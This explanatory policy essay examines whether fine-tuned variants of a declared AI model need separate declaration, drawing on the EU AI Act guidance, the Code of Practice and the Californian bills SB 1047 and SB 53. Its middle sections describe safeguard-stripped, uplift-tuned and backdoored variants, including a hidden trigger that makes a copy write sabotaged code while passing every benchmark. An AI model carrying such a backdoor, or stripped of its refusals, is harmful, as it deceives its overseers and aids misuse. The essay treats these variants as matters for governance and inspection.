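# Whether fine-tuned versions of a declared AI model count as new systems under an international agreement

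## What is declared, and how a declared model gets altered

Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would require states, or the laboratories inside them, to report their most capable models to a common body. A model that has been reported is called a declared model. The body knows that the model exists, can check what the laboratory wrote about it, and knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. But developers keep training models after they are declared, customers adapt them to their own work, and anyone who holds a full copy can change it. The agreement therefore needs a rule for whether the original declaration still covers an altered copy or the copy counts as a new system that must be declared separately.

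As of December 2026, no agreement that includes model declarations is in force. The question matters now because governments have started to talk and a few researchers have drafted agreements those governments might sign.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communications channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which notifications each side would give the other. Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers how AI is used and does not require any model to be registered.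 Britain hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" through its 2027 presidency of the G20. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed guardrails that include openness by developers about the risks they know of and checks by independent experts. Both would presumably eventually need a list of the models they apply to.

Work on draft texts has advanced further than diplomacy. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development, and remarked that few people had tried to draft a concrete agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have since written a far longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes definitions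 and numerical limits and is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the development of superhuman AI halted, and they acknowledge that the political will for their draft does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes an easier early stage, in which the two governments periodically disclose the capabilities of their high-consequence systems and give each other advance notice of major training runs. Even this stage would require a decision on whether retraining an old model counts as a major run.

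The think tank IFP has recommended that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare measures for verifying such promises. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn the goals of AI governance into claims concrete enough to check, and they caution that the mechanisms for checking them vary in maturity.

### Models, weights and training

The definition of "model" is not fully settled. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found about twice as many definitions of "AI system" and related terms as of "AI model". For present-day neural networks, they propose that a model consists of an architecture and trained parameters. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation there are, of what kind,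 and how they connect. The parameters, which engineers mostly call weights, are the numbers used in those calculations, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has both the architecture and the parameters, and enough chips, can run the model.

Sun and colleagues define a system as a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The distinction between model and system matters here because safeguards can be in the model or in the other components. A laboratory can train a model to refuse certain requests, which puts the refusal in the weights, or it can put a filter in front of the model that blocks the same requests. Switching off the filter changes the system but leaves the weights as they were. A court has already dealt with this distinction in the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss. It blamed the application's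 developer, not the underlying model, for obscene output because the application's own components had caused it.

Where the register lists models, the awkward cases are copies with changed weights. Such a copy is a variant, whoever made it, and the model it came from is its parent. Scher and colleagues draw their line in much the same place: their definition of the methods used to create frontier models takes in further training and leaves out prompting, which alters no parameters. ("New system" is therefore slightly loose as a name for a variant that needs its own declaration, since what has changed is the model.)

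A model's weights start as roughly random numbers. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. Scher and colleagues define post-training as any training run after pre-training, and they also count all training of a model older than the agreement. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Post-training gives a chatbot its manner, its tendency to refuse some requests, and much of its skill at long tasks.

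The model that the public uses is already a variant. The laboratory made it by altering a pre-trained base model and saved many intermediate versions along the way. Because the industry routinely makes altered copies, a declaration has to specify which set of weights it describes.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps. The usual estimate is

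training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in this rule of thumb is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each weight should change takes roughly four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, only the active ones count. The formula leaves out the computation used in reinforcement learning to generate the attempts the model learns from.

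A treaty would also have to specify how to count computing operations and which stages of training to include. Chips can calculate in more or less precise number formats, so Scher and colleagues count operations either as run or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records disagreement, in its review of treaty proposals, about whether a compute threshold should count pre-training alone or post-training as well.

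### What a declaration does

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of declarations. Under its scheme, organisations that own or use large numbers of AI chips confidentially report which clusters they have and what they do with them. A report on use would contain the model weights, the training and usage data and the training code. Because these are a laboratory's most valuable secrets, the inspector would use technology that runs agreed tests and reveals little more than the result.

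Inspectors have to check that the declarations are correct and complete. A party can cheat by describing a model falsely, by describing it honestly and hoping that nobody notices a missing approval or a forbidden dataset, or by leaving it out of the declarations.

Suppose an inspector finds a set of weights in a data centre that matches no entry on the register, and it turns out to be a fine-tuned copy of a declared model. One possible rule is inheritance, under which a variant takes over its parent's declaration, classification and duties. The copy then counts as declared, so its presence alone is not a violation, though the inspector may still object to how its holder guards or uses it. If the rules instead treat the copy as a new system, it is an undeclared model, and the inspector has found a violation before running any tests.

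The choice also affects who has to do the reporting and testing. Suppose a small software company fine-tunes a large model whose developer has published the weights. The EU's guidance calls such a company a downstream modifier. Under inheritance, the developer's report and tests also cover the company's copy. This saves money, but it is unclear how much can be learned about the copy from tests of the parent. If the copy is a new system, someone has to file a report and pay for new tests, probably the company, which may lack the staff and money to do so.

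Baker and colleagues give no general rule for variants, but in explaining how a halt on a dangerous model could work, they suggest in passing that further development would create a new model, with higher performance and a suspect training history. That seems right for a long continuation of training, but much less obvious for a variant somebody made in an afternoon. Their scheme would not reliably catch such a variant, because it covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. They also give a reason to care about which model a variant came from. When a model is open to misuse, somebody may have fine-tuned its safeguards away, or the safeguards may never have worked, and an inspector who only watches the model's behaviour may not be able to tell which.

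### Three hazardous variants

Most variants do not affect anyone's security. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model to write in a law firm's house style or use a hospital's vocabulary. The hard cases for an agreement are variants that are more dangerous or less trustworthy than the original model, and safety researchers make such variants on purpose.

A safeguard-stripped variant is a copy of a model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Researchers want such variants because refusals prevent them from measuring what a model can do. If a model refuses to help a tester with a pathogen, the tester still doesn't know how much help a thief could get from the same weights after removing the refusals.

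An uplift-tuned variant is a copy of the parent model trained further to be better at a dangerous task, such as breaking into computer networks. Its purpose is to estimate the upper limit of what the parent could be trained to do. If a determined group could improve the parent with some data and a moderate budget, tests of the unmodified parent will understate the risk, and the only direct way to measure by how much is to do the training.

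A backdoored variant behaves normally unless its input contains a hidden trigger. Because researchers plant the backdoor themselves, they know it is there and can test whether an auditing method finds it or further safety training removes it. A backdoored copy can pass every ordinary test that its parent passes, which matters for any rule based on behaviour.

In all three cases, a malicious actor could produce the same weights for a different reason, and inspecting them might not reveal that reason.

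### A running example

An imaginary declared model, Model P, makes the rival rules easier to compare. It has 4×10¹¹ parameters (400 billion) and was trained on 10¹⁴ tokens, so by the formula its training took 6 × 4×10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP. P has four variants. Three are hazardous, and the fourth is an extended copy, which P's developer made by giving a copy of P a large amount of further general training. All the figures are illustrative.

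| Variant of Model P | Further training, in tokens | Further compute, in FLOP | Share of P's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard-stripped copy | 10⁷ | 2.4×10¹⁹ | one ten-millionth |
| Backdoored copy | 10⁷ | 2.4×10¹⁹ | one ten-millionth |
| Uplift-tuned copy | 10¹⁰ | 2.4×10²² | one ten-thousandth |
| Extended copy | 4×10¹³ | 9.6×10²⁵ | 40 per cent |

Converting these rows into time may make the gaps between them easier to picture. Scher and colleagues rate the NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 trillion operations a second, and put the price of sixteen of them at about $500,000 in 2025. If those sixteen chips ran at half their rated speed, the arithmetic would take about 50 minutes for the stripped copy, the same for the backdoored copy, five weeks for the uplift-tuned copy, about 380 years for the extended copy, and about 960 years for Model P itself. These times count only arithmetic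 and ignore whether the chips' memory could hold the job. Of the four variants, only the extended copy is the kind of project that Baker and colleagues' scheme is meant to address.

### Two questions that get run together

Whether the stripped copy counts as a new system involves two questions: whether P's classification and duties pass to the copy (inheritance), and whether anybody must tell the agreement's body that the copy exists (notification). Answering one does not settle the other. For example, a British car that gets a new engine keeps its registration number, but its keeper must still tell the licensing agency about the engine.

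The rules could say that the stripped copy of Model P inherits P's status and does not have to be reported. The laboratory could then make dozens of these copies without any outsider knowing, though each would be bound by whatever security duties apply to P. The rules could instead say that the copy inherits P's status but requires a short notice, which would add a line to P's entry on the register. If the rules treat the copy as a new system that must be reported, it would get its own entry and its own tests.

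The remaining combination is worrying. If a drafter treats the copy as separate from P but applies a reporting threshold to the copy's own 2.4×10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny, P's duties would no longer cover the copy and no notice would be due. Hardly anyone would choose that outcome deliberately, but drafters could produce it by accident if they use a single number to decide both whether a copy inherits duties and whether it must be reported.

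Existing texts tend to concentrate either on whose model a variant is or on whether its training must be reported. The EU's guidance is mainly about whose model it is, and the test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the parent model's training compute. Scher and colleagues' draft is mainly about reporting. It makes training runs above a set size reportable whatever they started from, so it can largely leave aside which model a variant came from.

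## The variant inherits its parent's status

The EU guidance's one-third test applies only to those who modify someone else's model. When the company that trained the parent modifies it, the result counts as the same model, whatever the change. An international agreement could adopt this rule for every variant, and the case for doing so is fairly strong.

Almost everything dangerous about a safeguard-stripped copy came from its parent, P. The brief further training removed P's safeguards against answering questions about virology but added no knowledge of the subject. Anyone who stole P's weights could do the same, so the danger existed on the day P's developer declared P, and a declaration that left it out would describe P poorly.

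Inheritance also makes duties hard to avoid. If every altered copy counted as separate, a developer who wanted to avoid P's security duties could fine-tune P for an hour and present the result as a new and very small project. A developer could also split a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. A developer could train a model for 9×10²⁴ FLOP, release it, and later add another 2×10²⁴. Neither run reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1×10²⁵ exceeds it if both runs count toward one model.

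It is also hard to decide which changes create a new system, because developers modify models repeatedly and combine several methods. They quantise models (store the weights as less precise numbers, so that the model costs less to run), merge several copies by combining their weights, and distil models by training another model on their outputs. A register with a separate entry for every result would mostly record ordinary engineering.

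### The lifecycle reading

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define "model" broadly because of this difficulty. Under the AI Act, providers, the companies that put models on the market, are expected to manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. The Commission therefore had to decide when a lifecycle starts and what it includes.

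Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of the July 2025 text, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, which a footnote describes as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Any later work by the provider, or by someone else on the provider's behalf, is part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. If P's developer hired a contractor to make the uplift-tuned copy, the copy would still be P.

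Lawyers have read the passage the same way. Orrick's *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the text with an earlier working paper and concludes that later development by the original provider is "never a new model" and that the compute threshold applies only to downstream actors. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) also treats the large pre-training run as the central concept.

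The July document was a draft whose content the Commission had approved, and the formal version followed on 19 November 2025. Section 2.2 still covers the lifecycle in the Slovak edition, the European Commission's *Usmernenia Komisie o rozsahu povinností poskytovateľov modelov AI na všeobecné účely* (2025). BioDiritto's summary of the November version, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), words the rule slightly less strictly, saying that later development by the same provider, including distillation, "generally" stays within the lifecycle. A distilled model usually has its own weights, so one "model" can apparently be two different networks. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

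Under paragraph 24, a provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle and assess its systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A new copy does not get its own file, but the provider must keep P's file accurate as P changes.

A provider whose model passes the compute threshold may still argue that it should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. The European Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for this, because a well-guarded model still poses risks that somebody has to manage. Since adding safeguards cannot take P out of the class, removing them from a copy of P gives no reason to reclassify it.

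Inheritance is harder to defend for the extended copy, because its developer could use ten times P's original compute without ever leaving P's lifecycle. This does limited harm in EU law, where P's status brings duties that continue however large P becomes. It would matter a great deal if that status were a permission, as in an agreement that left declared models alone and banned new ones. A laboratory could then build its next flagship by continuing to train P, and inheritance would make the result legal. Baker and colleagues avoid this in their sketch of a halt by treating further development as the creation of a new model. An agreement that grants rights to declared models would need a similar limit on inheriting those rights, even if it set no limit on inheriting duties.

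### A definition that includes the worst versions

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the Act. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties with fines since August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

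Under the glossary of the Code's safety chapter, one model may exist in many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For assessing and reducing systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk. The definition expressly includes the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A provider therefore cannot test only the public version of P, even if that version refuses every dangerous request.

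Samwald and colleagues also list a model's vulnerability to theft and to "adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk that providers should consider. Safeguards must be robust enough for how the provider releases the model, including against fine-tuning attacks. The teams that test the model must have adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that complies with whatever the user asks. They must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and the Code names fine-tuning as one method for doing so. A provider may therefore have to make something like the stripped and uplift-tuned copies to assess P properly.

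The same definition covers versions that a company releases with different safeguards. P's developer might offer the public a version that refuses most hacking requests and give vetted security firms one that refuses fewer. Under the Code, a single Model Report would cover both, and the developer would send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to describe the versions on the market or in use, explain how their safeguards and risks differ, and compare test scores across versions.

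When the provider must update its report depends on how the second version affects the argument for P's safety. If the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that a deliberate change materially undermines that argument, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

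### When a variant has to earn its parent's standing

A variant that counts as the same model as its parent does not automatically get lighter scrutiny. Appendix 2 of the Code reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that compares well with a "safe reference model". The glossary narrows "model" to a single version for these comparisons, so an agreement could use the same test to compare a variant with its parent.

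The parent must first qualify as a reference. Normally, its provider must have taken it through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable, and given the AI Office the Model Report. The variant's provider must also have sufficient visibility into the parent's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes a provider has this visibility into its own models, and into other models if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the parent's risks are unacceptable.

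The first condition has a gap, because a model that was already on the market when the Code came out can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment. Many models would also predate an international agreement, and its drafters would be tempted to make the same concession. A variant could then inherit its status from a parent that never had to go through the full assessment.

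Once there is a reference, the variant must pass three tests. First, the provider must look for risks and foresee no route to harm that is materially different from those it foresees for the reference. Second, the variant's scores on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error, although the provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference between the two, in safeguards or anything else, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the variant's risk is higher. The provider must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information when applying the second and third tests.

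A variant keeps or loses its parent's status separately for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues specify four risks that every provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A variant fine-tuned for hacking might lose its parent's status for cyber offence but keep it for harmful manipulation.

If the variant passes for a given risk, the provider does not have to arrange independent external evaluations of that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. If it passes for every identified risk, the provider also no longer has to update the Model Report every six months. The provider must still do its own assessment and justify the claim of similar safety in the Model Report.

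A variant can also lose its inherited status. If the reference stops qualifying, for instance because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference or do everything the exemption had let it skip. This seems slow for a treaty, since an inspector who had just learned that P was dangerous would have to wait half a year for full tests of the variants that relied on it. The link between parent and variant is still worth adopting, but an agreement's register would have to record which parent each variant relies on so that inspectors would know which variants to re-examine.

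Small differences could also add up over a long chain of variants, each negligibly worse than the last. The Code appears to guard against this by requiring that any reference model released since the Code's publication has completed the full assessment. A variant that relied on exemptions presumably has not, so each new variant would have to be compared with a fully assessed ancestor.

### Judging the four variants of P

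Suppose that P's developer made all four variants and that the public version of P is the safe reference model. The lifecycle reading and the comparison test then give quite different results.

| Variant | Lifecycle reading | Comparison with public P | Do worst-version tests of P already cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard-stripped copy | Same model | Fails, because the known loss of safeguards raises the risk | Yes, as far as its abilities go |
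| Backdoored copy | Same model | Depends on what the trigger does and who knows about it | No |
| Uplift-tuned copy | Same model | Fails for the risk it was tuned for, and may pass for others | Only if the testers matched the extra training |
| Extended copy | Same model | Probably fails on benchmarks | No |

The backdoored copy can match P on every benchmark, so its status depends on whether the provider knows of a difference that matters. If researchers planted a trigger that makes the copy print a harmless phrase, they know about it and can reasonably conclude that the risk has not risen. If the trigger makes the copy write sabotaged code, they know that too, and the copy should fail. But a disgruntled employee could plant the second kind of trigger and tell nobody. The people responsible for the comparison would then honestly report no known difference, and the copy would inherit P's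 status even though they had applied all three tests correctly. The Code protects against this mainly through its security measures, which include checking training data for signs of tampering.

Whether the stripped copy passes depends on which version of P is the reference. It fails against the public version but would easily pass against a helpful-only version, which is nearly identical to it. A helpful-only version may not be a suitable reference, though, because P's developer probably judged P's risks acceptable on the assumption that this version would stay inside the company.

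### The objection that nobody hears about the copy

Critics of plain inheritance can fairly object that thirty stripped copies of P would leave no trace on the register.

Defenders of inheritance can reply that the regulator already knows what copies stripped of their safeguards can do. The Model Report must compare P's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out as much of its capability as they can. The regulator would learn nothing new from another stripped copy, and declaring it separately would repeat tests the developer has already done.

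This reply works better for some variants than for others. It is convincing about the stripped copy's abilities. P's file probably covers the uplift-tuned copy if the testers gave P as much well-chosen training as the copy received, but it may not if they gave P only a thousandth as much. The reply fails for the backdoored copy, because no test of P can reveal a trigger that somebody adds to a copy later.

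It fails for the extended copy as well, because nobody can test abilities the model does not yet have. Here the Code relies on updates. Providers must run lighter evaluations at suitable points, which they may define by the amount of training compute, and the Code gives a material change in capabilities as one example of a reason to revise the Model Report. The report must also outline how the provider intends to develop the model over the following six months. So the AI Office should hear about a project as large as the extended copy, even though it never produces a new model in the legal sense.

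Worst-version testing does not measure how exposed a copy is to theft, which matters even for the stripped copy. Thirty copies give a thief thirty targets, and some may be on machines with weaker protection than P's. Samwald and colleagues address this with security duties on unreleased weights, including a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds them. These duties end once the weights are public or deleted, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

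That registry belongs to the company. This may be enough in the EU, because the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, require a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as BioDiritto notes. The body running an international agreement would probably have weaker powers, and it might face a government that was helping its laboratory hide something. It would do better to combine inheritance with a short notice giving each copy's location and purpose. A company with an internal registry would already have most of this information.

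Developers could give some of this notice in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine and recruitment, under which later changes are judged against the first assessment. In one of Schnurr's examples, a provider recalibrates its surgical risk model using data from more recent patients. The provider had declared a plan for such changes, so the update probably does not count as a substantial modification. P's declaration could similarly list the kinds of copies the developer expects to make, how many, and on which clusters. A variant outside the plan would then need its own notice.

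Schnurr identifies two limits to the analogy. Providers choose how broadly to define the first assessment, so a laboratory would have a strong incentive to write a plan that covered almost anything. General-purpose systems also lack the baseline that the high-risk rules depend on, because nobody has assessed them against a defined purpose. An agreement would have to create that baseline, most plausibly by requiring the parent's declaration to include test results for the parent model's least restricted version and a record of how much further training the testers gave it.

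## A variant is new when the alteration used enough compute

In the cases judged so far, P's own developer made the copies. If an unconnected company obtains P's weights and trains them further, the lifecycle reading does not apply, because it covers only work by the original provider or on its behalf. For everyone else, the European Commission uses a rule based mainly on how much compute the alteration took.

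The rule distinguishes providers from downstream modifiers. A provider develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A downstream modifier alters somebody else's model and has none of a provider's duties unless the alteration is big enough to make it the provider of the altered model. That change of status is the closest EU law comes to treating a variant as a new system.

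Many laboratories let customers fine-tune a model through an API, a connection over which the customer's software sends training examples. The training runs on the laboratory's machines and the customer never holds the weights, so it may not be obvious which of them altered the model. The European Commission judges such cases one by one and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

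### How the one-third rule works

According to the AI Act's preamble, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. The Commission addressed this in paragraphs 60 to 71 of the July 2025 text. Under its general test, in paragraph 62, the modifier becomes the provider only if the altered model differs significantly from the parent in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from ordinary product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

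Under paragraph 63, an "indicative criterion" for the modifier becoming a provider is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission chose a share, rather than a fixed amount, because the same training costs more on a larger model. The formula for training compute makes the point clearer. If the parent has N parameters and trained on D tokens, and the modifier trains all of it on a further d tokens, the criterion is

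6 × N × d > ⅓ × 6 × N × D, which simplifies to d > D/3

The number of parameters cancels out, so the rule is the same for large and small models. In the simple case, a variant counts as new if the modifier trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute was used to train the parent model and cannot estimate it, paragraph 64 replaces the criterion with a fixed threshold. For a parent with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, where 10²³ is the amount above which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

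The Commission expects a modification above the compute threshold to change the model enough that companies building on the model and regulators need new documentation, and to use enough data to matter for the Act's copyright rules. Where the parent model carries systemic risk, the Commission also argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change the risk. This reason is more useful to a treaty drafter than the other two. The Commission concedes that few modifications now cross the threshold and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

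A modifier who crosses the compute threshold must provide technical documentation only for the modification, not for the whole parent model. The copyright policy and public summary of training content likewise cover only the data used for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The modifier has many more obligations if the parent carries systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the altered model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will, and must report its compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The notice can be due before training ends, since companies plan large runs in advance. The modifier must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. When the Commission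 limits a modifier's duties to "the modification", it does not mention these. The AI Office's earlier *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025) said explicitly that the modifier should assess systemic risk anew for the whole altered model.

Below the compute threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for the altered copy. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, unless the modifier markets the copy under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider what they did, so the law firm advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. That may work with paying customers, but a developer that had published its weights would have no practical way to find out who had altered them.

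### The rule applied to Model P

One third of P's 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP is 8×10²⁵ FLOP. If outside companies made all four variants, only the extended copy, at 9.6×10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed this threshold. The uplift-tuned copy would need more than 3,000 times as much compute to reach it, and the stripped and backdoored copies would need more than three million times as much.

Even the extended copy might not count as over the threshold, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are, in the company's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A company that had used 9.6×10²⁵ FLOP could in good faith report 7.4×10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

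Under the fallback, the same fine-tuned model, with identical training and weights, can count as new or not depending on whether the company knows or can estimate the original model's compute. Suppose a company fine-tunes P on about two trillion tokens, using 5×10²⁴ FLOP. If it knows P's compute, it can work out that the fine-tuning used about 2 per cent as much, and the copy is not new. If it does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, and the copy is new.

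The fallback has some logic. Any parent that carries systemic risk because of its compute used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so one third of its actual compute is always higher than the fallback threshold. A modifier therefore gains nothing by not knowing the parent's compute and has a reason to ask for it. However, P's developer can impose duties on its customers by not disclosing P's compute.

An international agreement could avoid the problem, because P's compute would be in P's declaration. The body running the agreement could answer yes or no when a company asked whether a planned run would cross the line. (It could not reveal the line itself without giving away P's compute, which is three times as large.)

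### A cheap change that matters

Suppose the outside company removes P's safeguards and publishes the result. The compute used for this change falls short of the indicative criterion by a factor of over three million. The modified model could still meet the general test, because a version of P that answers every request arguably changes systemic risk significantly.

The stripped copy could therefore be new under the wording of the guidelines. "Indicative" suggests that compute is evidence that the test is met, and Orrick agrees that factors other than compute could trigger a significant change. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also treats the significant change itself as the trigger and says that fine-tuning may cause one. The European Commission repeats both the general test and the word "indicative" in the FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk.

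However, the European Commission's separate FAQ on the guidelines gives a narrower rule. Modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported the rule the same way. A company that relied on this version would conclude that stripping P creates no new duties for it.

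The Commission's reasoning somewhat supports the narrow version. If large modifications need a new provider because the original one could not foresee their effects, then the original provider's risk assessment should cover the changes it could foresee. P's developer can foresee that somebody will remove P's refusals. This may be why the AI Office assumed in its consultation paper that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly, although researchers had been removing safeguards from open models since 2023.

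The same argument does not cover the backdoored copy, because P's developer cannot foresee what trigger an outsider will plant. If the trigger is harmful, there is a good case that the copy meets the general test, but the compute criterion would not identify it.

Within the EU, companies and officials may settle such cases by talking to each other. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expects to continue them. Two rival governments could not depend on such talks, because each would choose the reading that suited its own laboratories. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether reaching the compute threshold makes a variant new or is only evidence that it is new.

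The guidelines do not appear to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but describes the same thresholds as the 2025 text. The European Commission's download page (in Danish, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug*, 2025) still carried the date 18 July 2025 in late April 2026 and listed no revision, so Mayer Brown probably got the year wrong. However, a change may come through the compute threshold for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note, lists a review of that threshold among the Commission's priorities. The fallback is a third of the threshold, so raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would raise the fallback to 3.3×10²⁵, and the company in the example above would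 no longer have a new model.

### Two Californian ways of counting

California legislators have tried both a fixed compute threshold and a running total of compute. The fixed threshold was in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

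For a parent that only just qualified, the Californian line is close to the EU's one third. The difference is greater for larger parents. A company could train P on about 12.5 trillion further tokens before reaching the Californian line, but could train a model with ten times as many parameters on only 1.25 trillion. This is the unequal treatment that the Commission wanted to avoid. But a fixed line can be applied without knowing the parent's compute, so the odd result with 5×10²⁴ FLOP could not arise. In April 2025 the AI Office proposed fixed lines of roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP for parents with systemic risk and 3×10²¹ for others, which the Commission dropped in favour of the one-third share.

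SB 1047 classed altered copies below the compute threshold as "covered model derivatives". It required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill thus let models with small alterations inherit the original's status and treated those with large alterations as new, more explicitly than the EU guidelines do.

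California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Every variant of P is a frontier model under this definition, because P's own compute already exceeds the threshold.

However, the duties fall on "frontier developers", which the law defines by the compute a person has used or intends to use. On the plain reading, a company that made the extended copy from somebody else's P would have a frontier model without being a frontier developer, because its own 9.6×10²⁵ operations fall just short of 10²⁶.

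| What an outside company does to P | EU, P's compute known | EU, P's compute unknown | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the stripped, backdoored or uplift-tuned copy | Not new | Not new | Derivative of P | Frontier model, but no duties for the company |
| Fine-tunes P with 5×10²⁴ FLOP | Not new | New | Derivative of P | Frontier model, but no duties for the company |
| Makes the extended copy | New | New | New covered model | Frontier model, but no duties for the company |

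The two systems in force each reverse their treatment when P's own developer makes the change. The EU always treats the result as the same model. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law doesn't define that phrase.

### Who makes the change

Critics can reasonably ask why the extended copy should count as new when a customer makes it but not when P's developer does, since the weights could be identical. The AI Office's original plan, set out in its consultation paper, applied fixed thresholds to a provider's own modifications as well.

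On its Service Desk, the European Commission says it treats all of a provider's versions as one model "for now" because it is difficult to decide which changes matter and it wants to provide legal certainty. This is not entirely convincing, because the boundary is just as hard to draw for changes made by outsiders, and the Commission drew one for them anyway.

A better defence is that the rule allocates responsibility. P's developer already has to assess P's risks and keeps doing so whatever it adds to P. The customer has no such duties until a rule imposes them. On this view, the Commission needs a threshold for the customer but not for the developer.

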